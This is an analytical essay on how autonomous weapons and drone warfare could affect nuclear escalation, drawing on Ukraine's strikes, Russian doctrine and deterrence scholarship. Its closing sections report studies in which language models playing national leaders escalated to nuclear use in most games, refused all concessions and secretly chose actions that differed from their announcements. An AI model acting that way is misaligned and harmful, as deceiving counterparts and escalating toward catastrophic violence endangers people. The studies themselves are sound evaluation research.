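How quickly a mistake could lead to a launch depends on how a country keeps its nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States can launch some missiles within minutes of a warning of attack. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover an error. But in a long crisis, a government that feared an attack on its storage sites might want to join warheads and launchers early, losing that extra time.

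### Why belief may be enough

The term a is only what the defender believes, so the attacker's real capabilities do not appear in the calculation. Johnson argues that a swarm could therefore be destabilising even if it was neither intended as a disarming strike nor capable of one.

*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) builds on the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the confusion of war, military plans that favour attack, and the security dilemma, in which a measure that one state takes to protect itself looks threatening to another. Underwater drones could easily create a security dilemma. The United States might program them to follow only China's attack submarines, which carry no nuclear missiles. But Chinese commanders could not inspect the software, and they have few missile submarines to lose, so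 they might well conclude that the drones were looking for those.

A belief that a mission is low-risk could make this worse. An American planner might approve a drone search because it endangers no crew, but the Chinese commander would see it as a threat to the weapons meant to prevent a nuclear attack. If China sent its own drones to drive the searchers away, machines would be fighting near a missile submarine, and neither government would necessarily know which side had started it.

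Horowitz and colleagues doubt that autonomy will make most nuclear arsenals easy to destroy, but they agree that a false belief that it will could still lead governments to take dangerous precautions. It is harder to say how common such beliefs are, and Johnson concedes that the Chinese example needs a better understanding of how Chinese strategists think about escalation. Government spending gives some indication. According to *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026), India now fields submarine-launched ballistic missiles and North Korea is exploring them. Governments would be less likely to spend money on these missiles if they expected drones to find the submarines, although they might do so anyway if every other place to put missiles seemed worse.

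### What it takes to find a submarine

Missile submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to destroy. Some observers expect large numbers of uncrewed vessels to change that by making the sea "transparent". Horowitz and colleagues test this idea by listing what a navy would have to do. It would need to detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine, locate it exactly, and track it until a weapon arrived. The process can take hours or days, and the submarine may escape at any point.

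Detecting submarines with small, cheap drones is difficult because the drones' sensors have a short range. A drone that can detect a submarine within a distance r covers an area of πr². The table shows how many drones would be needed to watch one million square kilometres of ocean at once, an area roughly twice the size of Spain. The ranges are illustrative, since real ones vary with the water, the sensor and the submarine.

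| Detection range | Area each drone covers | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 13 sq km | about 80,000 |
| 5 km | 79 sq km | about 13,000 |
| 10 km | 314 sq km | about 3,200 |
| 20 km | 1,257 sq km | about 800 |

The true numbers would be higher because the circles have to overlap and the drones have to recharge. If each drone spent half its time travelling or recharging, the navy would need twice as many. Some underwater gliders draw energy from differences in water temperature and can stay at sea for very long periods, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. The table also shows that doubling the sensor's range cuts the number of drones needed by three-quarters.

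Recent technical work suggests that submarines remain difficult to detect. Detection still relies mainly on sound, and *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) describes how background noise can badly affect passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. Physicists have also considered looking for the neutrinos from a submarine's reactor, which pass through seawater almost unhindered. According to the 2026 antineutrino paper, an earlier study of this method by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, was "rather negative".

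The drones would also have to share what they found. Underwater signals travel only short distances and carry little data, so a swarm needs relays on the surface or in the air, which an enemy can jam. Signalling can also reveal the drones, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on thousands of them cooperating. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) reports that underwater vehicles on covert missions mostly work alone to avoid being detected this way.

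Even after drones confirm that they have found a submarine, they may lose it. If the submarine moves at 20 kilometres an hour and the nearest armed ship is three hours away, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres by the time the ship arrives, unless the drones have followed it. Covering that circle would take more than 140 drones with a 5-kilometre detection range. Arming the drones would avoid the three-hour wait, but would make them larger and more expensive.

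Johnson replies that a navy could watch chokepoints, the narrow waters that submarines pass through on their way from port, instead of the whole ocean. This would take far fewer drones, since ten with a 5-kilometre range could span a strait 100 kilometres wide. But Horowitz and colleagues think only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through chokepoints to reach their main targets. China can reach the same targets with land-based missiles. Any country could also protect its submarines with decoys and jamming, or by destroying the drones.

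Both sides of this argument cite the same British rear admiral, John Gower. Johnson quotes his view that a fairly even spread of sensors could support "a viable search and detection plan" in the open ocean. Horowitz and colleagues cite his warning that even the waters around Ireland would need a great many sensors. Both may be right, because a workable plan could still need more drones than any navy has. For now, the critics' technical argument is stronger. A navy with thousands of drones might sometimes find a submarine, but to prevent retaliation it would have to find all of the enemy's submarines at nearly the same time.

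### Mobile missiles and small arsenals

Many countries put missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases and hide. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making such missiles easier to destroy. They assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft help watch the roads between passes.

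A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move 16 kilometres between passes. Software could search the pictures for launchers much faster than human analysts, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that a faster search solves only part of the problem. The defender would use decoys and camouflage. It would also try to blind the satellites and shoot down the drones, particularly if a conventional war had already begun.

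The attacker has to destroy every launcher, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of a force of ten. Against a hundred launchers, the chance is 0.6 per cent. A shared weakness, such as a broken code that revealed every position, would make the larger force much less safe than this calculation implies.

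SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. It also thinks China is probably expanding its nuclear forces partly in response to American conventional weapons. If so, the fear of losing its weapons has so far led China to build more of them rather than plan to use them early.

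### Ukraine's strikes on the early-warning radars

Ukraine has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces several times, so some of this reasoning can be checked against events. But the drones were probably not autonomous weapons in most cases, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons.

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked a radar station at Armavir in southern Russia. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of its two radars (Liang, 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). A few days later, drones attacked another station, at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, but did no visible damage to the radar. Both stations are meant to detect incoming ballistic missiles early enough for Russia to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed.

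Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, found this partly plausible for Armavir. The radar there was entangled, since it could probably detect some of the conventional ballistic missiles that the United States had given Ukraine. But it covered only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea, and Ukrainian missiles were getting through there anyway. The radar at Orsk was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

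Acton thought other radars could make up for most of the damage, but he worried more about what Russia would expect next. If Ukraine considered all such radars legitimate targets, it might attack more of them. Russian leaders might also suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Acton did not believe it had, but he thought Russian officials must at least have considered the possibility. If Russia became less sure of its warning system, it might then launch nuclear weapons on a false alarm.

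The United States told Ukraine it was concerned. On 3 June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argued that the world may briefly have come closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident. That is possible, but there is no public evidence that Russia came close to using nuclear weapons.

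The radar strikes fit the first part of the mechanism well. Ukraine attacked sensors for reasons it described as conventional and damaged a system that Russia needs to detect a nuclear attack. The later steps either did not happen or happened out of public view. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether the strikes made its leaders doubt they could retaliate.

Autonomy probably mattered little in Ukraine's drone strikes on Russia's radars and bomber bases. SIPRI calls the drones "AI-enabled", but a radar station doesn't move, so Ukrainian planners could choose it before launch. Software may have helped the drones navigate without selecting their targets.

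### The attack on the bombers

A year later Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. Its security service, the SBU, began planning the operation more than 18 months beforehand. It smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked the trucks near air bases. On 1 June 2025 the cabin roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000.

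The drones hit four bases, one of them more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed because munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including a third of the bombers that carry Russia's cruise missiles. Independent counts are lower. The Insider considered it most credible that 12 to 14 strategic bombers, up to 15 per cent of the fleet, were out of service at least temporarily.

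Reports differ on how much the drones did by themselves. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* says they located and struck targets independently. Bondar, also writing for CSIS, found no public confirmation of that. In Bondar's account, pilots outside Russia flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks while an autopilot kept them stable, and image-recognition software may have helped pick out weak points such as fuel tanks. Winberg, in *We have the technology*, also saw human pilots steering the drones in the videos the SBU released. National Security Journal reports that the SBU described combining AI algorithms with "manual operator intervention".

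The videos, which are the best evidence, suggest that the drones were remotely piloted with some automated help. An autonomous attack is not hard to imagine, since the bombers were large, parked in the open and easy to recognise. Such an attack could also have worked without a phone network, which Russia could have switched off.

The SBU's people had left Russia before the launch, so C in the rule B > C + qL was close to zero for them, and Ukraine could hope to destroy aircraft that were attacking its cities. Ukraine probably could not have sent crewed aircraft to the same bases. An uncrewed weapon made it possible to attack part of a nuclear arsenal that had seemed out of reach.

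Radars stay in one place, and bombers return to their bases. *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak 2025) explains that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have runways long enough for its heavy bombers, and that Russia had built no shelters for them. Starchak expects that similar attacks could follow on submarines in port. Cheap drones are therefore a more immediate danger to nuclear weapons at their bases than to submarines at sea. A country that could keep few of its submarines or launchers away from base would have the most reason to worry.

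### What Russia's doctrine allowed

Between the two attacks, in November 2024, Russia published a new nuclear doctrine. In the 2020 version, Russia had reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack threatened "the very existence of the state". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, the new one requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus.

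Three other clauses in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) bear on drone attacks:

- Russia may consider nuclear use if an adversary's actions affect critical state or military facilities whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
- It may also do so on reliable data that aircraft, missiles or uncrewed vehicles have taken off on a massive scale and crossed its border.
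- It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

Russia did not write the first clause in response to autonomous weapons or the strikes on its bombers. Acton had described a similar provision in June 2024, when the older doctrine was still in force. The doctrine leaves the decision to the president, so Russia might use nuclear weapons under these conditions but has not promised to. PISM, in *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, interpreted the doctrine mainly as an attempt to intimidate NATO and did not expect it to make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely.

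CSIS concluded that the attack on the bombers met the first condition, but that is debatable. By its own figures, bombers carry only 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads, and Starchak did not consider the losses critical to Russia's ability to retaliate. The second condition also fits poorly, because the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border. The doctrine was written to discourage drone attacks, yet it is unclear whether it covered the most damaging one Russia had suffered. This vagueness lets Russia's president do nothing, but an attacker also cannot tell from the text where the nuclear threshold lies.

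### What Russia did

Russia's public reaction in June 2025 was restrained. Its officials called the attacks state terrorism, according to Global Voices' *How the impact of ‘Operation Spiderweb’ is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025). President Putin told President Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

Starchak's explanation is that Russia's bombers had become conventional weapons in practice. They were launching cruise missiles at Ukraine, so both governments could see why Ukraine would want to destroy them. Entanglement may have reduced the danger here, because the attack's conventional purpose was more obvious than any nuclear one. The opposite was true at Orsk, where the radar had no clear role in the war.

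Russia's reaction also seems to depend on who it thinks is responsible. It said little when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023. In November 2024, after Ukraine used Western missiles against conventional targets in Russia, Russia fired a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile into Ukraine. The strikes on less sensitive targets drew the stronger nuclear signal, apparently because Russia saw the West as responsible. This is worrying for a crisis between two nuclear powers, where the attacker would itself be a nuclear state.

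### Why the lack of nuclear use proves little

Starchak writes that the operation demonstrated that such attacks within a local conventional war "will not provoke a nuclear response from Moscow". One outcome can't support such a general claim. Suppose one analyst thinks an attack like this has no chance of leading to nuclear use, and another puts the chance at 2 per cent. Both expect no nuclear use, so neither has much reason to change their mind when none follows. Someone who had thought the two analysts equally likely to be right should now favour the first by 50.5 to 49.5.

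The outcome does count against more alarming predictions. If the second analyst had put the chance at 50 per cent, the same person should now favour the first by two to one. Russia's restraint is decent evidence that an attack on its bombers does not usually lead to nuclear war. But a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would be an enormous risk to take for a dozen bombers, and it is hardly possible to distinguish that risk from no risk on this evidence.

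Ukraine's attack also carried unusually little risk of nuclear escalation. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to fear that it would destroy the rest of the Russian arsenal. The danger came from what Russia thought the United States might do. If American or Chinese drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russia would have had to consider whether missiles were coming next. Russia also had most of its warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. A country with a few dozen weapons at two or three bases could not have reacted so calmly to the loss.

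Successful attacks may encourage more attacks. In September 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian radar, probably a Nebo-M worth $100 million, 120 kilometres behind the front (Stanovych, *A Ukrainian Hornet drone hit a Russian radar*, 2026). In October Ukraine's navy said that a missile strike had destroyed six fighter-bombers at an airfield in the Voronezh region (The Moscow Times, *Ukraine Says Missile Strike Destroyed 6 Russian Warplanes at Voronezh Airfield*, 2026). Neither target was like the early-warning radar at Armavir, but strikes on radars and airfields have become ordinary. Russian officers may have grown used to them, which would make an overreaction less likely. Other governments may also have concluded that attacking a nuclear power's bases is safer than they had thought, and could then attack those of a country with a smaller arsenal.

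### Could autonomous weapons reduce reliance on nuclear weapons?

But Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also argue that cheap autonomous weapons might make weaker countries feel less need to threaten nuclear war. Countries often rely on nuclear weapons because their conventional forces are weak, and autonomous weapons could help them defend themselves conventionally. Much of the technology in these weapons comes from private companies and spreads quickly, while stealth aircraft and jet engines are much harder to copy.

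Pakistan, for example, relies on nuclear threats to deter even conventional attacks. If a few thousand autonomous drones could halt an Indian armoured advance, Pakistan could wait longer before considering nuclear use. Ukraine's experience gives this idea some support, since it has no nuclear weapons but has used cheap drones to do great damage to a much stronger enemy. PISM's view that Russia's 2024 doctrine reflects the weakening of its conventional forces also fits, because it suggests that countries rely more on nuclear threats when their conventional forces are weak.

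Autonomy could also help if software that sorts through large amounts of surveillance data showed leaders that an attack on a radar was isolated and that no missiles were moving. This would lower a in the earlier calculation. However, Horowitz and colleagues note that some kinds of automation could be useful when one side has them and harmful when both do. Reacting at machine speed might give one country's leaders more time to think, but if both countries do so, neither may have much time left.

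The levelling argument also depends on who buys more. Horowitz and colleagues accept that autonomous weapons could instead give one country a decisive conventional advantage and push its rival towards nuclear threats. India could afford many more drones than Pakistan. Some might only destroy tanks at the border, but others could search for Pakistan's nuclear missile launchers, and Pakistan would have to plan for both.

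## Whether restraint about nuclear use weakens

Autonomous weapons could raise the danger of nuclear war by bringing states to the nuclear threshold more often, through extra crises, limited wars and strikes that endanger nuclear forces. They could also make leaders more willing to cross that threshold. To test the second claim, researchers would have to compare leaders facing the same situation and see whether those who had lived through years of fighting between machines were more willing to order a nuclear strike than those who hadn't.

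Doubling the number of crises in which leaders seriously consider using nuclear weapons would raise the total risk of nuclear use about as much as doubling the chance that someone orders it in each crisis. The remedies would differ, because rules for encounters between drones might prevent some crises but would do little about leaders who had come to see nuclear weapons as usable.

Scholars attribute nuclear restraint mainly to fear of retaliation, a taboo on nuclear use, and a clear line between nuclear and conventional weapons that both sides recognise. The loss of machines could affect each differently.

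### Fear of retaliation

Suppose a leader would gain 50 units from a nuclear strike that stopped an invasion fleet, and nuclear retaliation would do 5,000 units of damage. The strike is worthwhile only if the leader puts the chance of retaliation below 1 per cent. The gain and the damage are the same whether the war has so far destroyed a thousand drones or killed a thousand soldiers.

Drone fighting might still lead the leader to expect a milder response to other things, if the rival has not retaliated for thirty lost drones. But even if that cut the expected chance of retaliation from 60 to 30 per cent, the chance would still be thirty times too high. Fear of retaliation is therefore probably the source of restraint that drone fighting is least able to weaken, as long as leaders believe the rival's second-strike forces would survive.

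A nuclear strike on machines could be an exception. If the invasion fleet were uncrewed and far from land, the leader might expect the rival to respond with a nuclear strike on some uncrewed ships. The damage might then be only 60, and even a 50 per cent chance of it would be an expected loss of 30, less than the gain. This assumes that a nuclear exchange would stay confined to uncrewed ships. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, a Nobel lecture on the non-use of nuclear weapons, Schelling (2005) recalls the usual argument against that assumption, that once armies start using nuclear weapons there is "no natural stopping place".

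Replacing soldiers with machines could also remove one reason for considering nuclear use, the need to save trapped troops. In Schelling's account, the question of nuclear use first came up in the Korean War, when American and South Korean troops had retreated to the area around Pusan and seemed unable either to hold out or to leave. In 1954, American officials discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. A government would feel less pressure to rescue a garrison of machines, though it might still be desperate to keep the territory they were defending.

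### The nuclear taboo

Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since neither opponent had any. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a widely held belief that it is wrong to use nuclear weapons first. Because the taboo is a belief, it could weaken for years while the record of non-use continued.

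The taboo was not inevitable. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, complained about a "false distinction" between atomic and other bombs and wanted to remove the taboo. President Eisenhower said in 1955 he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Tannenwald argues that a worldwide protest movement, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons built up the taboo, often against American wishes. By 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon" and that no nation had used a nuclear weapon for "19 peril-filled years".

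Tannenwald finds that the core of the taboo is the moral belief that it is wrong to kill innocent people and cause excessive destruction. A nuclear strike on a swarm of autonomous weapons over the open ocean might kill nobody, so that objection would be weaker. Schelling suspects that Dulles saw the 1955 crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, as a superb chance to dispel the taboo. The United States could have used small nuclear weapons against an invasion force at sea or on beaches without civilians. For a government that also wanted to dispel the taboo, fleets of autonomous weapons would be even better targets because they would have no soldiers aboard.

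This may be the most direct way for autonomous weapons to weaken the taboo, though it depends on someone wanting to break the taboo. The taboo developed without an exception for careful use. Tannenwald describes how the view that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves eventually prevailed, after a long contest, over the view that a weapon's morality depends on how an army uses it. In the late 1950s, some military planners thought small nuclear weapons would escape the taboo. According to Schelling, they were wrong, even though a nuclear weapon could by then be less powerful than the largest conventional bombs.

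Scholars disagree about how strong the nuclear taboo is today. Some call it only a tradition, which would be easier to abandon. People who think it is weakening usually blame political leaders. The Watson Institute's *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (2018) describes an article in which Tannenwald explored the threat from the first Trump administration. *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*, which Stanford's CISAC republished in 2022, blames the war in Ukraine. That war has also involved more drones than any other, so it will be hard to separate their effect from that of Russia's nuclear threats.

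### Lines that both sides recognise

Schelling's explanation depends less on morality. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still limit a war if both notice the same line and expect the other to notice it. During the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China. Chinese aircraft coming from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips before attacking, so the raids officially started in Korea. Touching down first made little military sense, but it kept to a rule both sides understood.

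The line between nuclear and conventional weapons works in the same way. A rule against using any nuclear weapons is easy to recognise, whereas a rule against using only "large" ones would invite arguments about size. American critics of the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation, feared that governments would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would blur the line for all of them. Tannenwald accepts that clear lines help but points out that people had to create and defend this one, especially as nuclear weapons became smaller.

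Losing a drone does not blur the difference between a nuclear explosion and a conventional one. But drone fighting could weaken the limits that armies reach before nuclear use, such as those against sending troops into a war or crossing a border. Schelling notes that governments treat supplying equipment as a much smaller step than sending soldiers. In his example, a single company of American infantry would seem like greater participation in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. A drone may count as equipment even when it does a soldier's job. In May 2025, India sent loitering munitions as far as Karachi and Lahore and called this a measured response. It would have been hard to describe sending troops that way.

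If borders no longer limit where two rivals send their machines, the rivals will have fewer obvious places to stop escalating before nuclear use. They may then come close to using nuclear weapons more often, even if they are no more willing to use them. If states put nuclear warheads on some of their uncrewed craft, conventional and nuclear attacks would also become harder to distinguish, because a defender could not tell which kind of craft was approaching. CNAS's proposed pledge not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft would help prevent that.

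### The habituation argument

After many clashes between machines have ended harmlessly, leaders may also wrongly conclude that they know how to control escalation, and take larger risks. Suppose a leader starts with experience equivalent to 20 confrontations, one of which escalated badly, and so puts the risk at 5 per cent. After another 80 harmless drone clashes, the record is one in 100, and the leader's estimate falls to 1 per cent.

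That estimate may be sensible for the next drone clash, but the leader is wrong to apply it to a different kind of attack, such as a strike on an air base full of people. In the rule B > C + qL, suppose the benefit B is 10, the leader's own casualties C are 1 and the loss from escalation L is 300. If q is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 4 and the leader orders the strike. If q is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 16 and the leader holds back. The 80 drone clashes provided very little evidence about strikes on air bases, so the estimate for this strike should have stayed near 5 per cent.

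India's record gives the argument some support. An Indian army chief concluded from the Kargil war that limited war was possible, and later Indian strikes went deeper into Pakistan. But even if habituation explains this, it only made India more willing to use conventional force. An overconfident attacker may cross the other side's nuclear threshold by mistake, while the defender remains as reluctant as ever to use nuclear weapons. This danger is serious, but it falls under the first claim, about how often states reach the threshold.

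Getting used to drone fighting would make leaders readier to use nuclear weapons only if they concluded that they could control a nuclear exchange because they had controlled exchanges of drones. Some might reason this way about a single small nuclear weapon. But the objections to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers once proposed for digging canals and harbours, suggest that this is a large leap. According to Schelling, the decisive objection was that they would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and so reduce the inhibition against nuclear weapons. That worry was about familiarity with nuclear explosions themselves, which drone fighting does not create.

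History mostly supports the view that clashes between autonomous weapons would not weaken restraint about nuclear use. Governments have fought many long and bloody conventional wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and the inhibition seems to have grown stronger for much of that time. Schelling never heard any public discussion of Soviet nuclear use in Afghanistan, even though the Soviet Union faced a damaging and humiliating defeat there. If wars that killed many thousands of soldiers did not weaken the inhibition, clashes that kill nobody seem unlikely to do so.

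Conventional weapons may even have helped preserve restraint about nuclear use. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union publicly denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing, which would have been useless in a nuclear war. NATO was also building up its conventional forces. Schelling calls this an unacknowledged form of arms control, because each side was paying for the ability to fight without nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons could also help preserve restraint if they make weaker countries less reliant on nuclear threats, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest.

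A stronger version of the habituation argument is that frightening crises may renew restraint, and a generation of leaders who had known only crises between machines might never have been frightened in that way. Schelling, for example, thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 contributed to the revulsion against nuclear weapons among President Kennedy and his advisers. Nobody has tested this argument. In one possible experiment, officials would read a history of a rivalry with either twenty harmless drone clashes or none, and then decide whether to use nuclear weapons in the same crisis.

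### Experiments on automated nuclear launch

The experiments closest to this question concern automated nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. The idea comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer may gain the same advantage.

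The idea has a partial precedent in the Soviet system known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

In the experiments, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. The participants, all British, first read that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. This threat had two versions. In the human-controlled version, Putin had given the order to the Russian military. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public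 read one version, and members of Parliament read both in random order.

The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Opposition to defying the threat | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Higher | 13 percentage points higher |
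| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Higher | No significant difference |

The first survey included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the two later surveys because it might have exaggerated the difference. In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one.

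The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a human or a computer controlled the launch, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when a computer did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either could be right, but with 117 participants and three outcomes, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

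Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first survey, 35 per cent of people thought Russian nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, and 56 per cent did after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Explicit threats also made the British public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons, which is a drawback for Russia.

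These experiments show that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective, at least when the target knows the threat is automated. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real rival might doubt that, since it could not inspect the software.

These results are much weaker evidence about restraint, because participants decided whether to defy a nuclear threat, not whether to make one or carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz did not expect automation to lessen the moral constraints on nuclear use, but they didn't measure this. An automated launch system could bypass those constraints without weakening them, because a computer has no fear of retaliation or sense of taboo unless its designers build in a substitute.

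Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional autonomous weapons to future research, and their results may not apply to such weapons. An automated nuclear threat is frightening because of what the machine would do if nobody stopped it. A conventional drone that fires automatically might destroy one ship, and the target's government would then have time to decide how to respond. Automation could therefore make a small conventional threat more believable without making anyone more or less likely to use nuclear weapons.

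### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

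At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning a strike on the enemy's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

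Payne concludes that the models drew a line between tactical nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war, which is not where human leaders draw it. This may be because the models have no fear, or because they learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical weapons as usable. Payne also raises the possibility that the human taboo is weaker than it looks, since we know only about crises that ended without nuclear use.

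Some of the games illustrate the habituation argument. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all of those it played against other models, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. In one game, it had built a record of restraint over 18 turns. On the next turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through. GPT-5.2 instead launched a large nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. The pattern Gemini relied on had been accurate until circumstances changed. Human leaders could make the same mistake about a rival that had always tolerated the loss of its drones.

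The rules of the game may explain much of the nuclear use. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model trying to win therefore had a reason to escalate that real leaders, who would have to live with the destruction, do not have. In League and Dawson's game, the AI players mostly avoided war until one side had to settle a dispute on its own terms. Those players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered, and they propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out.

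Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models a simpler test made up of single questions about what a state should do. The whole study collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts whole games, each with many decisions. Games in Payne's study averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the choice of models and the way each side reacted to the other.

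The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (about 31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent).

The language of the question can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a board game in which nuclear launch was always the best move and only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Given the later results, Nazir and Imtiaz generalize far too much when they say, in their commentary *The Algorithm and the Bomb*,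 that the 2026 simulations proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo.

### What the models cannot tell us about human leaders

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with people directly. The researchers gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They based the simulated players on the backgrounds of the 107 experts in an early version of the study. Players first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon to defend an American carrier group. In the scenario, the president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

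The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the models chose, which suggests they would be poor substitutes for particular leaders. All three models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how to compare models with experts.

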